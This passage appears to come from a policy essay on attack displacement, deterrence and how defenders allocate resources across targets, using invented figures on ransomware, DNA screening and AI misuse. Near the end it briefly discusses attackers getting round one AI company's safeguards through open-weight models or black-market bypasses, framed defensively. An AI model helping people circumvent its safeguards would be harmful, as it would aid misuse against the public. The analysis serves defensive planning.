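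Displacement can be acceptable even when every attack moves to another target, if the new victims can cope better. In a guide for the COPS Office, the US Justice Department's community policing office, Guerette gives the example of protecting elderly people or children at the expense of less vulnerable members of the community. By the same reasoning, a ransomware attack on a furniture company is better than one on a hospital. Guerette warns that such displacement raises ethical problems.

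### When deterrence works

Deterrence works only if investigators can identify the attacker, police or courts can reach him, and the punishment takes away something he values. If any one of these conditions is missing, meeting the other two does almost nothing to deter him.

Suppose investigators identify half of a group of attackers and police can arrest a fifth of those identified, so one attacker in ten faces punishment. Identifying every attacker would raise that to one in five, while extradition agreements that let police arrest everyone identified would raise it to one in two. This government should spend additional money on diplomacy before forensics, unless the agreements are impossible to get.

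American universities that buy synthetic DNA meet all three conditions. But a ransomware operator in Russia is usually out of reach, and an attacker who expects to die in the attack has little to lose.

Trager and Zagorcheva, in *Deterring Terrorism*, dispute the common argument that terrorists are too irrational to deter. Keohane and Zeckhauser, in *The Ecology of Terror Defense* (2003), are more doubtful that threats of retaliation can be the main tool. They compare terrorism to pollution, which comes from a stock that builds up but that governments can reduce. The comparison suggests that even an arrest that deters nobody is useful, because it removes some of the capacity to attack, at least until a replacement arrives.

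### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Casual attackers do $10 million of harm a year, organised criminals $50 million, and other capable actors, such as states, $100 million. The defender can afford only one of three programmes, which cost the same.

| $ million a year | Casual attackers | Organised criminals | Other capable actors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm before any programme | 10 | 50 | 100 | 160 |
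| Share that hardening blocks | 60% | 40% | 10% | |
| Share of the blocked harm that is displaced | 20% | 50% | 90% | |
| **Saved by hardening** | 4.8 | 10 | 1 | **15.8** |
| Share that deterrence prevents, after replacement | 15% | 10% | 15% | |
| **Saved by deterrence** | 1.5 | 5 | 15 | **21.5** |
| Share that resilience prevents | 10% | 10% | 10% | |
| **Saved by resilience** | 1 | 5 | 10 | **16** |

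Against organised criminals, for example, hardening blocks 40% of $50 million, or $20 million. Half of that reappears elsewhere, so the net saving is $10 million.

Deterrence has the highest total, although hardening saves more against both casual attackers and organised criminals. This ranking depends on the 15% in the column for other capable actors. If the true figure is below 9.5%, resilience is better than deterrence, and if it is below 9.3%, hardening is too.

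That 15% is the hardest number in the table to estimate. Such attackers are few and work in secret, and governments don't announce the attacks they decide against. Past cases are little help, because the fall in Chinese hacking in the mid-2010s may have had other causes, and tougher American laws had no detectable effect on terrorism.

If the true figure is anywhere from 0% to 30%, deterrence would save between $6.5 million and $36.5 million. Resilience looks better to a cautious defender because the $16 million it saves depends less on what attackers decide.

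Research on the question could therefore be valuable. Suppose 0% and 30% are equally likely. A defender who had to guess would choose deterrence and save $21.5 million a year on average. A defender who knew the answer would choose resilience at 0% and deterrence at 30%, and save $26.25 million a year on average, so knowing the answer is worth up to $4.75 million a year.

The hardening estimate is also uncertain, because it assumes that displaced attacks do the same harm as the ones they replace. If the attacks that the other capable actors switched to did 25% more harm, hardening would slightly increase the total harm from that group, and the total saving from hardening would fall from $15.8 million to about $13.6 million.

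A defender can also split the money. The first part of a budget usually achieves the most, since a sensible hospital fixes its worst weaknesses first. If half the money buys 70% of each programme's effect, an even split between hardening and deterrence saves about $25 million, allowing for some overlap, which is more than any single programme saves. But if half the money buys less than about 60% of the effect, the defender should put it all into deterrence.

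### Adding a rare catastrophe

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of a biological attack that does $1 trillion of harm (these figures are also invented). The average harm is $10 billion a year, more than 60 times that of all the attacks in the table combined.

DNA screening blocks half of the attempts, and 60% of the blocked attackers find another route. Screening therefore stops 20% of attempts altogether, which lowers the yearly chance of a successful attack from 1% to 0.8%. This reduction is worth $2 billion a year, about 93 times as much as the deterrence programme.

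The conclusion holds under much more pessimistic assumptions. If 95% of blocked attackers found another route, screening would still be worth $250 million a year. If the chance of an attack were one in 9,000 instead of one in 100, screening would still be worth slightly more than the deterrence programme.

A 1% chance is within the range that experts consider plausible. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. American agencies often value preventing one death at $10 million or more, so such an epidemic would do at least $1 trillion of harm. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists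 at solving laboratory problems. The researchers then tested existing models and found that they had already matched the virologists, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030.

With safeguards on AI models and mandatory DNA screening, the experts' estimate fell to 0.4%. This reduction is far larger than the one in the example, perhaps because it combines two measures. These estimates are opinions about an event with almost no track record, so they are better evidence that the risk deserves attention than of its exact size.

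Evidence that screening works has to come from testing the suppliers, because it would take many centuries of attack records to tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.8%.

Multiplying a tiny chance by a huge loss can also justify almost any expense. A better test is to compare screening with other ways of reducing the same risk. If faster detection of outbreaks cut the harm of a biological attack by 10%, it would be worth $1 billion a year, half as much as screening. But it would also help against natural epidemics, and that benefit, which the example leaves out, could easily make up the difference. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, finds that health systems often detect outbreaks only after they have begun to spread, and suggests testing wastewater and sampling the air.

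### What models of strategic attackers add

Displacement depends on how the defender spends the money, because attackers respond to what they see, but the worked example treats it as a fixed percentage. Economists and political scientists have modeled how attackers respond to defenses since the September 2001 attacks, mostly for terrorism.

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who divides resources between several targets and an attacker who sees the defences before choosing one target to attack. The attacker chooses the target where its value to them multiplied by the chance of success is highest. The defender doesn't know exactly how much the attacker values each target.

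A simpler version, in which the attacker and defender place the same value on each target, shows why protecting only the most attractive target can be a mistake. A successful attack does $100 million of harm at a hospital, $90 million at a power company and $80 million at a water utility, and without protection every attack succeeds. The defender can reduce the chances of success by a total of 80 percentage points across the three targets.

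| How the defender spends the 80 points | Expected harm at hospital | At power company | At water utility | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100 | 90 | 80 | 100 |
| All on the hospital | 20 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| 35 on the hospital, 27 on the power company, 18 on the water utility | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

Spending all the money on the hospital makes it very safe, but the attacker moves to the power company and the expected loss falls by only $10 million. Spreading the money lowers the expected loss by $35 million, because the attacker no longer has a better target to move to.

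Against a storm equally likely to hit any of the three sites, the defender would instead do better to put everything into the hospital. The expected loss would be $63 million, compared with $65 million if it spread the money. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, likewise conclude that, in general, a defender should concentrate on priority sites against chance and protect the most vulnerable sites against an enemy. Neither policy matches the common practice of giving each site money in proportion to its risk.

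Spreading the money achieves little when there are too many targets. If there were ten hospitals, ten power companies and ten water utilities, the same 80 points would lower the expected loss from $100 million to only $92 million. Bier (2005), a plainer account of the model, calls it "a hopeless task to defend large numbers of individual assets". In the model, when there are enough targets and they all look alike to the defender, the best choice is to protect none of them.

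The alternative is to defend something that every attack depends on. Powell's *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) extends the problem to border defence, intelligence and operations against terrorists, which protect every site at once if they succeed. In the example with three targets, a shared measure has to cut every attack's chance of success by 35% to match the best use of the 80 points, but with 30 targets it only has to cut it by 8%.

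Defending a point that all attack routes share can protect every target at once. This is a strong argument for fixing software at its maker, disrupting the payment services that ransomware gangs share, and preparing health systems for any disease. Deterrence can also protect every target at once. But the defender has to check that all the routes pass through the shared point. One company's AI safeguards don't meet this condition, because attackers can use open-weight models instead.

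Bier's example of a gap is an American programme that checked shipping containers at the foreign ports that sent 80% of the containers entering the United States. The programme might achieve a lot if smugglers kept using the same ports, but nothing if they could switch to the ports that sent the other 20%.

A target can be too secure. If protecting embassy buildings pushes terrorists towards killing diplomats in the street, a slightly less secure embassy might be better overall. In Bier and colleagues' model, the defender sometimes prefers to leave a target weaker even when strengthening it would be free. Few governments would dare to do this deliberately, and they seldom know enough about attackers' second choices to do it well. It is more practical to spend the next dollar on protecting the likely second choice than on making the first even stronger.

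Separate owners may also spend too much, because each has a reason to be better protected than its neighbours. The result can be an expensive race that mainly moves attacks around. Bier suggests that when the US Postal Service made its mail more secure, some of the risk may have moved to private carriers such as FedEx. Owners spend too little on LoJack and DNA screening because these measures also protect others, so governments should save their subsidies for measures of this kind.

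The models are less clear about whether to keep defences secret. In Bier's version, the defender does better by announcing its defences, because this steers the attacker towards less harmful targets or deters them. But that result assumes the defender can add protection in small amounts everywhere. An aircraft either has an air marshal or doesn't, and if there are too few marshals for every flight, it is better to hide which flights have them. The same reasoning applies to DNA suppliers that either screen orders or don't.

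In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007), Powell considers a defender who knows better than the attacker which sites are weak. Spending heavily on a weak site protects it, but if the attacker can see the spending, it may also reveal that the site was weak.

Hardening and deterrence together can prevent an attack when neither would alone. The ransomware gang described at the start valued attacking the hospital at 30, attacking the clinic at 20 and taking a job at 12. If the hospital fixes its software, the gang attacks the clinic. If police instead double the gang's chance of punishment from 5% to 10%, attacking the hospital is still worth 20, more than the job, so the gang attacks it. If both happen, attacking the hospital is worth nothing and attacking the clinic is worth only 10, so the gang takes the job.

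Bier explains why combining hardening and deterrence has limits. When attackers give up little by attacking, making them give up more makes hardening more useful, because more of them are then close to deciding against an attack. Once attacking means giving up a lot, few attacks remain for hardening to prevent. This is why countries spend little on defending themselves against their allies.

All these models assume that the attacker observes the defences accurately and compares the options sensibly. Bier notes that they leave out hackers who attack the best-protected systems for the challenge. The models also assume the defender has a complete list of targets, which is optimistic when AI may help attackers find new ones.

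### How to measure displacement

A defender has to start measuring before the new protection takes effect. Nobody can monitor everything, so the first step is to list the substitutes attackers would find easiest. The table gives some examples for AI misuse.

| New measure | Likely substitutes | What to record beforehand | Possible comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company tightens its identity checks | Resold accounts, open-weight models | Prices of resold accounts, and which models investigators find in attacks | Countries where the checks start later |
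| Hospitals add a second login step | Clinics, companies that supply hospitals | Attacks and ransom payments at all three | Organisations that the same gangs rarely attack |
| More DNA suppliers screen orders | Suppliers that don't screen, orders split between suppliers, benchtop machines | How many test orders get through by each route | Countries whose rules haven't changed |

The price of a substitute can indicate how hard it is to get, even when nobody can count its users. Clymer and colleagues suggest that an AI company should buy up known ways around its safeguards on the black market if the price falls to something a novice might pay. The company could also use that price to track whether its safeguards were getting stronger or weaker.

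Without a baseline, defenders can mistake existing misuse for displaced misuse. In the 1980s, police in Newport News, Virginia, closed a street-corner marijuana market, and some officers believed the dealers had moved to another corner nearby. Closer inspection showed that the dealers there sold heroin, that none came from the closed market, and that they had been there before it opened. People noticed them only after the marijuana market drew attention to street dealing. AI companies could easily make the same mistake if they start looking for misuse of open-weight models only after tightening their own rules.

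The third step is to choose two groups to compare with the protected one, like the surrounding ring and the distant area in the earlier burglary example. For AI misuse, the likely substitutes take the place of the ring. Guerette's guide sets three conditions for the substitute group:

- There is a good reason to expect attacks to move there.
- It is similar in size to the protected group, so that a change is large enough to notice.
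- No other new measure affects it.

The guide applies the method to a project in a poor neighbourhood of rented homes in Lancashire, England. Crime fell from 207 incidents to 110 in the project area and from 178 to 157 in the surrounding area, while it rose slightly in the comparison area. Allowing for that rise, the project prevented 104 crimes in the project area and 27 in the surrounding area, a net effect of 131.

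The substitute group is informative only if the measure worked. Bowers and Johnson explain in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity* (2003) that an evaluator can't blame a measure for displacement unless crime fell where it applied. If attacks on the protected hospitals didn't fall, a rise in attacks on clinics must have another cause.

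For computer crime, the comparison group is the hardest part to get right, because attackers can move into it. Suppose 100 hospitals get better security and 100 similar ones don't, and each group had 20 attacks the year before. Afterwards, the protected hospitals have 10 attacks and the others have 26. The total fell from 40 to 36, so if nothing else changed, the better security prevented four attacks and moved six to the other hospitals. Comparing only the two groups after the change would wrongly suggest that it prevented 16.

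One solution is to protect different shares of hospitals in different countries, for example 20% in one group of countries and 80% in another. If attacks shift to unprotected hospitals, those hospitals should suffer more attacks in countries where most hospitals are protected. This method only detects shifts by gangs that tend to stay in one country or language, so the evaluator should also track the total number of attacks worldwide.

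The evaluator should keep counting attacks for several years, although Guerette's guide notes that most evaluations last less than two. The guide also recommends recording how serious the attacks are, to distinguish benign displacement (a shift to less serious attacks) from malign displacement (a shift to more serious ones).

Defenders will miss some displacement, since offenders may move to places that share no data or to crimes that victims rarely report. When attackers are too few or too well hidden to count, defenders can test whether substitutes are available. If one DNA supplier starts screening and a tester can still get the same DNA from another company the next day, an attacker probably can too.
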